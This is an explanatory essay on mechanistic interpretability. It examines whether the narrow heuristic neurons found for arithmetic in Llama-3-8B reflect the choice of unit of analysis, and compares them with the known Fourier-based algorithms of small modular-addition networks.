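# Are heuristic neurons in language models an artefact of the unit of analysis?

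## Neurons, features, subspaces and weights as ways to divide a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in the field now mostly study large language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. A model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, too many to explain at once, so researchers divide it into parts and explain those. The kind of part they choose is the unit of analysis, and the most obvious choice is the single neuron.

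The choice of unit matters to a dispute about arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) divided several language models into neurons and concluded that the models calculate with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, rather than a single algorithm. Other researchers studied the same kind of computation using other units and described something more orderly. The heuristics may be a fact about the model, or an artefact that appears only when the model is divided into neurons.

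### The residual stream and the MLP

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" has four. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer two blocks add something to the vector:

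$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

The running total $r$ is the residual stream. The term $a$ comes from the attention block, which moves information from one token position to another. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and every block reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. When the model answers correctly, "158" gets the highest logit.

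Inside an MLP block is a hidden layer, typically about four times as wide as the residual stream. Each coordinate of that layer is a neuron. In the plain design of older models such as GPT-J, and leaving out constant terms, neuron $n$ computes an activation $h_n$, and the block's output is a sum over neurons:

$$h_n = \sigma(w_n \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

Here $x$ is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The product $w_n \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in the direction of the input weights $w_n$. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's output is the vector $v_n$ scaled by its activation. Multiplying $v_n$ by the final scoring matrix gives the tokens whose logits the neuron raises. In the last layer, this is nearly all of a neuron's effect. If the neuron is in an earlier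 layer, later blocks may also use $v_n$ for something else.

Llama uses a gated version, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights:

$$h_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

This design is called SwiGLU when $\sigma$ is Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. It is now standard, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Gating complicates statements of the form "this neuron fires for X". Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, so it adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

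In every MLP, whatever it computes, the sum over neurons is exact and has no order within a layer. So the fact that many neurons add up to an answer cannot by itself distinguish a bag of heuristics from a tidy algorithm. The claim of Nikankin and colleagues also requires that the neurons fire according to narrow and apparently unrelated rules.

### Why the neuron axes are special, and why they may mislead

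The choice of axes for the residual stream is arbitrary. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it, and get a model with identical behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful.

The hidden layer of an MLP is different, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotation changes the computation, so the axes are part of how the network works. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis can lead training to align meaningful properties with individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora,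 Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as the explanation for its finding that small sets of neurons can account for a behaviour.

Even when features have a reason to line up with neurons, they may not. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five properties of an input in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more properties than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works because a space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows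 exponentially with $n$. These directions overlap slightly, so the properties interfere, and each active property looks like a weak signal of several others. Rare properties interfere less because they seldom occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls them the natural candidates for superposition.

If a language model represents more properties in a layer than the layer has neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated properties. These neurons are called polysemantic. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of units of analysis, gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly tend to share a meaning, while a wider mixture of inputs activates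 it more weakly.

A researcher who tests a model only on arithmetic may label a neuron "results between 150 and 180" when the same neuron has other functions in other text. The label could also be correct but incomplete, if the neuron carries only part of something that the model spreads over many neurons.

### Three other units

The word "feature" is confusing because researchers use it for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four, including neurons, directions and the entries of a learned dictionary, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

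A dictionary feature is a direction that a second, specially trained network has learned. That network receives a vector $x$ from the model, computes a large number of activations $f_j(x)$, each zero or positive, and uses them to weight a set of directions $d_j$. Training minimises

$$\Big\lVert y - \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$$

so the weighted sum must come close to a target $y$ while few features are active at once. In a sparse autoencoder the target is $x$ itself, and the result is a description of what the model holds at one point. In a transcoder the target is $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and the result is an imitation of what the block does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built transcoders to follow computations through MLP blocks, which is hard with autoencoders because one of their features usually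 involves a great many neurons. A transcoder is itself an MLP, only much wider and mostly silent. The resemblance runs the other way too: keep only the strongest activations of an ordinary MLP and, as Shabalin and Piotrowski observe, the outcome is a narrow transcoder. But the neurons belong to the model, and the transcoder is an approximation that leaves some error.

A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining a few directions, such as a plane inside a space of thousands of dimensions. Sometimes no single direction in it means much, and the meaning lies in a shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count such a shape as a unit only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent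 or never active together. For numbers the basic shape is the Fourier feature, a pair of directions that encode $n$ as

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With period $T = 10$, all numbers that share a last digit land on the same point of the circle. A helix combines several Fourier features with one direction along which the number grows. However, a smooth shape may not represent a smooth quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a model's state along the weekday circle, and the model's behaviour changed in steps, as if the circle were seven separate states.

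Parameter components divide the weights, where dictionary features and subspaces divide the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, meaning it responds to one input direction, $V_c$, and writes to one output direction, $U_c$. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but it uses only the matrix itself and never yields more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces and choose them by their effect on the whole model's output. The pieces must add up to the original weights. On any one input, only a few should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or in part, should not change the output. Pieces from several matrices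 can be grouped into one component.

A neuron is a small piece of the weights. In Llama it consists of three vectors, $g_n$, $u_n$ and $v_n$, and Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons from the angles between these vectors, without running the model on any text. The neurons therefore already split each MLP matrix into rank-one pieces that sum exactly to the matrix, with each piece corresponding to one coordinate axis of the MLP's hidden layer. Researchers search for parameter components to find out whether a different split would need fewer pieces per input.

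The same activation can look quite different depending on the unit of analysis. Suppose the residual stream contains a Fourier feature of period 10, which arranges numbers on a circle by their last digit, and one neuron's input weights point towards the numbers ending in 6. With a suitable threshold, the neuron fires for last digits 5, 6 and 7. Someone who plots the neuron's activations will correctly see a narrow rule about last digits, and someone who plots the feature's plane will also be right to see a circle.

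### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it uses a pattern they see in a plot, since the pattern alone does not show this. In activation patching, they take two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". They run the model on the second prompt and save the activation of one part, such as a neuron. Then they run it on the first prompt, replace that part's activation with the saved value, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "158" falls or that of "38" rises, the part carries information that affects the answer.

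The information a patch carries depends on the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces only the difference between the two runs. The prompts above differ in both numbers and in the operator. Pairing "226 − 68 =" with "226 − 69 =" would isolate the second number.

In ablation, the researcher replaces a part's activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and checks what the model gets worse at. This doesn't require a second prompt for comparison. The average is usually the better choice, because the part's activation may never be zero in normal use.

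Ablation also gives a way to grade a proposed mechanism as a whole. Keep the proposed parts, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour is left:

$$F = \frac{M(\text{proposed parts}) - M(\text{nothing})}{M(\text{whole model}) - M(\text{nothing})}$$

This quantity, $F$, is called faithfulness. $M$ can be any measure of performance; Nikankin and colleagues use the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. For example, with made-up numbers, if the whole model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the proposed parts alone 0.9, then $F = 0.7/0.8$, or about 0.88. Arora and colleagues add the reverse test, completeness, in which they ablate the proposed parts and keep everything else. The score should then drop to nearly zero.

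The reverse test matters because models contain redundant components. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer. Copying the right activation into one of them restores the answer in a failing run, so that neuron is sufficient. But it isn't necessary, because if it is ablated in a successful run, the other neuron still produces the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that neither measurement sets a limit on the other without further assumptions. We would expect this redundancy from a bag of overlapping heuristics, and ablating one neuron at a time will understate their importance.

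A high faithfulness score applies only to the prompts tested. It does not show that the proposed parts are the smallest possible set, and a set of dictionary features or a subspace might score equally well.

### Three questions in the word "artefact"

Calling heuristic neurons an artefact could mean that the named neurons do not cause the model's behaviour, that other units give a shorter or more general description of it, or that finding these neurons does not show that the model has no algorithm.

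A pocket calculator shows how the answers can differ. Each digit on its display consists of seven bars. The lower-left bar lights up for 0, 2, 6 and 8, a rule as odd as any neuron's. Cutting its wire turns an 8 into a 9 and a 6 into a 5, so the bar does help to show the number. But it is shorter to say that the display shows a digit, since the rules for all seven bars follow from the shapes of the ten numerals. We also can't tell from the rules whether the calculator's chip adds by carrying or looks up its answers in a table.

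By contrast, the warning lamps on a car's dashboard for oil, doors and seat belts have no description shorter than a list of them, even though cutting a wire removes a warning. If a calculator had a second display that merely copied the first, its bars would follow perfect rules, but removing that display would change no result.

Patching and ablation provide evidence about whether a unit causally affects the model's behaviour. To judge which unit gives a better description, we need to compare how long each account is, how much behaviour it covers, and whether it predicts what the model does on new inputs. Failing to find a shorter account is some evidence that none exists, but the evidence is weak if the search covered few units.

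Whether a model uses an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined. Mueller and colleagues treat an algorithm as essentially a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise. By that standard, a full list of heuristics, with all their effects, would be an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a single cohesive procedure like the column addition that children learn. A model might lack that procedure and still use another, such as turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. A neuron that fires for last digits 5, 6 and 7 could appear in either kind of model.

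## Addition and subtraction neurons in Llama-3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) investigated whether language models learn a reusable procedure for arithmetic or memorise the sums in their training data. They started with whole blocks of the model and worked down to single neurons. They studied four models: Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. None had extra training in arithmetic.

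The four-token prompts look like "226 − 68 =", with any of the four basic operators and numbers from 0 to 300. The correct answer must be a single token, which excludes negative results in every model and results above 520 in GPT-J and Pythia. The model therefore has to produce the whole answer in one pass, at the position of the equals sign, and can't finish one column before starting the next as a person can on paper. Llama-3-8B gets 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions right, compared with 30% and 4% for Pythia.

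### From whole blocks to 3,200 neurons

To find the parts that matter for "226 − 68 =", the researchers used activation patching, with a second, randomly chosen prompt such as "21 + 17 =". They patched one attention head or MLP block at a time, at one of the four positions, and recorded the probabilities of the two answers, $r = 158$ and $r' = 38$. They defined the effect of a patch as

$$E = \tfrac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

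where $P$ is the probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it. With made-up numbers, if the patch raises "38" from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers "158" from 0.9 to 0.6, the two ratios are 3 and 1.5, and $E$ is 1.25. A patch that changes nothing scores zero. Because the measure counts relative changes, a small movement in an unlikely answer can dominate it. However, Nikankin and colleagues found the same components at the top when they used logits instead.

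The results suggest that Llama-3-8B computes the answer in three stages. First, the MLP block in the first layer adds information about each number at that number's own position. One neuron there fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. Next, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, such as a head in layer 16 that copies the first number and a head in layer 15 that copies the second. The MLP blocks in the upper half of the model then work out the answer at the equals sign. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal vectors. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards.

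These heads and MLP blocks make up the circuit. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations and was 0.97 for addition and 0.98 for subtraction. Addition and subtraction needed six attention heads each, while multiplication needed 20.

They then patched the neurons of the later MLP blocks one by one and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer and 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, and set the others to their averages. They ranked the neurons separately for each operation, and for an average pair of operations, 54% of the neurons on either list appear on both. The MLP blocks below layer 16 stayed intact, so the 1.5% covers only the half of the model that writes the answer, and arithmetic as a whole needs more neurons.

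The 3,200 neurons cannot memorise every addition with operands from 0 to 300 by storing one each, because there are 90,601 such additions.

### How a neuron gets its label

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation as colour on a map, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. In subtraction, neuron 12439 of layer 24 is active when the result is between 150 and 180, which makes a diagonal band on the map. The researchers also checked which answers each neuron's output vector promotes, and for this neuron they are again the numbers from 150 to 180. On "226 − 68 =" it therefore promotes "158" along with about thirty other numbers, and other neurons have to separate "158" from the rest.

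Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a direct heuristic. Indirect heuristics are neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers, which isn't enough to determine an answer. Their output vectors often carry information for later layers rather than directly making the right answers more likely.

An algorithm then compared every neuron with every rule on a list. If $k$ prompts satisfy a rule, the algorithm takes the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active, and labels the neuron with the rule if at least 60% of them satisfy it. For direct heuristics, the algorithm first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the score that its output vector gives to the correct answer, so the top prompts are those where the neuron helps most. For example, there are 45,451 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative result, and 4,216 of them have a result from 150 to 180.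 A neuron gets the label "result from 150 to 180" if at least 2,530 of its own top 4,216 prompts have a result in that range.

The researchers wrote the list of rules after looking through the maps. The list has five types of rule, and the first three types can concern either operand or the result.

| Type of rule | When the neuron fires | Example in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in an interval | Subtraction, result from 150 to 180 (layer 24, neuron 12439) |
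| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction, result divisible by 8 (layer 29, neuron 1647) |
| Pattern | Certain digits have certain values | Addition, result with 6 in the tens place (layer 31, neuron 2919) |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtraction, raises "0" (layer 30, neuron 8806) |
| Multi-result | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers (division only) | Division, result 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24, neuron 9306) |

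The algorithm assigned at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The maps of the remaining neurons showed no clear pattern.

This percentage is less informative than it sounds. A neuron can match several rules that describe the same thing. Neuron 9208 of layer 31 fires for sums in the 250s and has separate labels for results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and a 5 in the tens place. Labels can also be imprecise. The ten number tokens that the "divisible by 8" neuron in the table raises most strongly are all multiples of 16.

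The threshold of 0.6 is also much easier to reach for broad rules. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on parity would overlap with the rule "first number even" by about 0.5. A neuron whose activation doesn't depend on whether a number is between 150 and 180 would overlap with the rule for that range by only about 0.09. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of which labels were correct, and they chose the threshold by estimating the number of false matches and misses by hand.

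The share of neurons that receive a label also depends on the rules in the list. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same matching method to addition in Llama-3-8B, but used only rules about single digits of the result. The method labelled 66 of their 320 most important neurons, about 20%. Yet a linear classifier trained on the activations of all 320 neurons together identified each digit of the result with more than 90% accuracy. As a group, the neurons therefore carry much information about digits that their individual labels don't capture.

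### What the model loses without these neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels by removing neurons. In their first experiment, they took one rule at a time, set every neuron with that label to zero, and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that do not, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on the others.

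The researchers give two reasons why most answers are still correct after the 29-point drop. Many neurons don't fire on some of the prompts that their rule covers, and several rules support each answer. For example, "226 − 68 =" matches both a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for even first numbers, so removing the neurons for one rule leaves the neurons for the other.

In their second experiment, they listed the rules that each correctly answered prompt satisfies and removed the neurons that fit those rules best. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that the prompt does not satisfy. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

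The ablations by Du and colleagues support the same conclusion. Setting their 320 neurons to zero reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%. There is little doubt, then, that the model relies on the identified neurons for addition.

The evidence for the labels is weaker. The algorithm gives a neuron a direct label according to where the neuron contributes most to the correct answer. Removing the neurons that contribute most to "158" should make the model worse at "226 − 68 =" whether or not the rules describe those neurons well. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts and check whether the model can still subtract. For example, a neuron could have one fixed value inside the band from 150 to 180 and another outside it. In the faithfulness test, the neurons kept their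 real activations, so the high scores support the choice of neurons but are little evidence that the rules capture what the neurons do.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The incorrect prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average, although the researchers had suspected that they had too few. The neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly higher on the correct prompts, and the researchers conclude that the model fails because its heuristics support the right answer too weakly. This finding is tentative, because the difference is slight and each group had only 50 prompts. They also contrast the model's mistakes with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but a model that followed an algorithm with imprecise internal numbers would make occasional mistakes too.

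### Heuristics during training

A finished model might contain the remains of an earlier mechanism, or heuristics might have replaced an algorithm during training. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints from many stages of training. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest that was reasonably good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000.

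The final model's heuristic neurons acquired their labels gradually. Each stage also had other heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but the ones that lasted accounted for 79% of the joint contribution on average. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On the project's website, Nikankin and colleagues write that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

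This inference has two problems. First, the evidence comes from a model that gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right even after training, so it may be more relevant to how models that are bad at arithmetic develop than to Llama-3-8B. Second, the experiment can detect another mechanism only if it works without the heuristic neurons. If those same neurons carried out an algorithm together, they could still appear gradually, and the model would still fail without them at every stage.

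### Word problems and Python code

The neurons found in the earlier experiments, whose prompts all look alike, are not specific to that format. In Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, a shared set of neurons does the arithmetic in the later layers for symbols, word problems and Python code. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer are enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model, provided the attention heads and earlier layers stay intact. Without the shared neurons, performance collapses.

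Sometimes a model solves a problem in one format and fails on the matching problem in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrects more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrects almost none.

This is good evidence that the neurons are real working parts of the model. If the model had learned separate tricks for each kind of text, it would need different neurons for each, and the transfer would fail. But the successful run has already produced the right answer, so the transfer shows that these neurons carry the answer, but not how they compute it. Copying the subspace of the residual stream that the neurons write to might repair just as many failures.

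The labels are also less stable across formats than the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, only 54% of the labelled shared neurons for addition and 24% of those for subtraction have the same kind of rule in all three formats. Both figures are far above chance, and partial agreement is higher. But if a neuron has the same function in all three formats while its label changes, the label probably describes that function incompletely.

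### From narrow rules to "no algorithm"

Nikankin and colleagues state their conclusion with varying confidence. In the introduction they write that models may not be using a single, cohesive algorithm, but in the abstract they write without qualification that models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. On the website they infer from the "current lack of an arithmetic algorithm" that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture.

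The flat version depends on the heuristics being unrelated to one another. The experiments do not establish this, because they match neurons to rules one at a time and do not test whether the rules follow from something simpler. Showing that the neurons are jointly necessary does not show that the heuristics are unrelated either, since the parts of an algorithm are also jointly necessary.

Some results from Du and colleagues suggest that the rules are related. They tried to change the last digit of the model's answer to one they chose. They set the 50 neurons most important for the original digit to zero, and gave the 50 most important for the new digit their average activations when the answer ends in that digit. This worked 81% of the time overall, but the success rate varied greatly with the pair of digits. For answers ending in 0, it was 99% for a change to 1, 95% for 2, 30% for 4 and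 37% for 5, then rose to 93% for 9. For answers ending in 9, it was 99% for a change to 0 and 22% for a change to 4.

Ten separate heuristics for the ten digits would not explain why changing 0 to 9 is easy and changing 0 to 4 is hard. But on a circle of last digits, 9 is next to 0 and 4 is nearly opposite. Du and colleagues noticed that distant digits were harder, and they suggest that the helical representation of numbers in language models may explain this.

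A circle of last digits is a Fourier feature of period 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already described addition in terms of such features. It reported that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer with slowly varying features, while attention layers mainly do modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues consider this account partial. They note that Zhou and colleagues studied models with additional training on arithmetic, and they argue that the four operations also involve many other features, as well as heuristics that rely on the Fourier features.

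Their reply is partly convincing. Adding angles does not obviously require a special neuron that makes "0" a more likely answer when both operands of a subtraction are equal, and an account of addition need not extend to integer division. But they concede that some heuristics are built on Fourier features. If so, a few circles might account for many modulo and pattern rules.

Several later studies describe the neurons in this more orderly way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), the source of the helix account, models the input to each neuron as a periodic function. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 addition neurons by their periods. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of larger groups, each of which handles one digit of the answer. On this view, rules and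 compositional mechanisms can coexist.

In experiments on small parts of networks and on candidate algorithms, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that one circuit can have several interpretations and that several algorithms can match the internal states of the same network. So neurons that fit a set of rules well could also fit an algorithm well.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two relevant limitations. They defined the rule types by what people can recognise on a map, and they say a method without this bias would be better. They also studied only models in which one token can hold several digits. A model that reads digits one by one might work differently, because human methods of addition rely on separating a number into digits. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that reads digits one by one, does differ in one respect. It only has to produce the next digit, and Baeumel and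 colleagues found no neurons sensitive to the units digit when the model was about to write the hundreds digit.

The argument lacks a comparison with a model known to use an algorithm. If the neurons of such a model also looked like a collection of narrow rules, finding narrow rules in Llama-3-8B would not be evidence that it doesn't use an algorithm.

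## Modular addition in small networks, where the algorithm is known

Small networks that do modular addition provide this comparison. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 gives 3 when the modulus $p$ is 12. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Researchers can train one in minutes and test it on every possible input. They have worked out in detail what many of these networks compute.

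Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p = 113$. The network first memorised its training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly, and soon got nearly all of them right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The network couldn't be looking up answers to pairs it had never seen, so Nanda and colleagues searched its weights for a procedure.

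### The Clock and the Pizza

They found that the network turns each number $a$ into Fourier features with the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. This network used five frequencies, and so five circles. For each one, the attention and MLP blocks compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle with identities such as

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

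The logit for each candidate answer $c$ is then a sum of terms $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, one per frequency. Every term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. This procedure is now called the Clock algorithm because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does.

Nanda and colleagues also ran the strict test that is missing for the Llama neurons. They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the values that a single-frequency formula predicts for them. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's hidden layer that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

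The Clock has to multiply a feature of $a$ by a feature of $b$, which attention makes possible. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks with $p = 59$, and in some of them they fixed the attention so that it weighted all positions equally. Such a network can only average the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The MLP therefore only has to find out which line the midpoint is closest to, or, in the image that gave the algorithm its name, which slice of the pizza it lies in. The resulting logit is

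$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. If $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

### How fuzzy rules add up to an exact answer

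The derivation of a formula from single neurons is easiest to follow if the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution on a network trained with ReLU for $p = 23$. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with $x^2$ or $|x|$, but fell to about 4%, the level of chance, with $x$ or $x^3$. This is because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the $x$ terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons.

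Take $M$ neurons with the same $\omega$ and with phases $\varphi$ spaced evenly around the circle. Each has an activation $h$ and gives the answer $c$ an output weight $v(c)$:

$$h = \big(\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi)\big)^2, \qquad v(c) = \cos(\omega c+2\varphi)$$

The sum of the two cosines equals $2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\cos\big(\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)$. Squaring this and applying $2\cos^2 x = 1+\cos 2x$ to both factors gives

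$$h = \big(1+\cos\omega(a-b)\big)\big(1+\cos(\omega(a+b)+2\varphi)\big)$$

Multiplying by the output weight turns the product of two cosines into a sum:

$$h\,v(c) = \big(1+\cos\omega(a-b)\big)\Big[\tfrac12\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos(\omega(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the square brackets is the same for every neuron. The other two depend on the phase, and they cancel over the whole group if $M$ is 3 or at least 5. (With four neurons, $4\varphi$ is always a whole number of turns, so the last term survives.) What remains is

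$$\sum_{\varphi} h\,v(c) = \frac{M}{2}\,\cos\omega(a+b-c)\,\big(1+\cos\omega(a-b)\big)$$

Unless $a$ and $b$ are exactly opposite, this is largest at the right answer.

We can check this on a clock face, with $p = 12$ and $\omega = 30°$. Three neurons have phases 0°, 120° and 240°, and the problem is 2 + 3.

| | Phase 0° | Phase 120° | Phase 240° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.25 | 3.48 | 1.87 | |
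| Added to the logit of 4 | −0.13 | 3.48 | −0.93 | 2.42 |
| Added to the logit of 5 | −0.22 | 3.02 | 0.00 | 2.80 |
| Added to the logit of 6 | −0.25 | 1.74 | 0.93 | 2.42 |
| Added to the logit of 8 | −0.13 | −1.74 | 1.87 | 0.00 |

The output weights of the three neurons are largest for 0, 4 and 8 respectively. None of them prefers 5, yet 5 wins.

A plot of the 120° neuron over all 144 pairs would look like a blurred rule with exceptions. The neuron is most active when the sum is near 4, as long as the two numbers aren't too far apart. It is inactive on 5 + 11, although that sum is also 4 modulo 12. It also promotes answers near 4, so it has both features of what Nikankin and colleagues call a direct heuristic.

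This neuron would also pass their matching test. Sixty pairs have a sum from 2 to 6, and at least 54 of them (90%) are among the 60 pairs on which the neuron contributes most to the right answer. The threshold for a label is 60%. Part of an exact trigonometric algorithm can therefore receive the label "result from 2 to 6", so such labels cannot show that a model has no algorithm.

A single frequency is rarely enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. In the example, the wrong answers 4 and 6 score 87% as much as 5. With $p = 113$ and one frequency, the best wrong answers score 99.8% as much as the right one, so a little noise could reverse the order. A second frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around its circle, which moves the closest wrong answers further from the right one. On the clock face, when $a$ and $b$ are equal, adding a group of neurons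 with frequency 5 cuts the best wrong answer's score from 87% to 50% of the right one's. Several frequencies also help with pairs $a$ and $b$ that are nearly opposite on one circle, because when the modulus is prime they are usually closer together on another.

Some of the flaw remains even when the network uses every frequency. He et al. proved that a network with squared activations, all frequencies and balanced phases scores $a+b$ highly, and $2a$ and $2b$ about half as highly. These false peaks come from the factor $1+\cos\omega(a-b)$. They do no harm if the network's logits are large enough.

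### The neurons of trained networks

Training produces something close to this construction. In He and colleagues' 512-neuron network, each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave of one frequency, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase. Among neurons that share a frequency, the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle.

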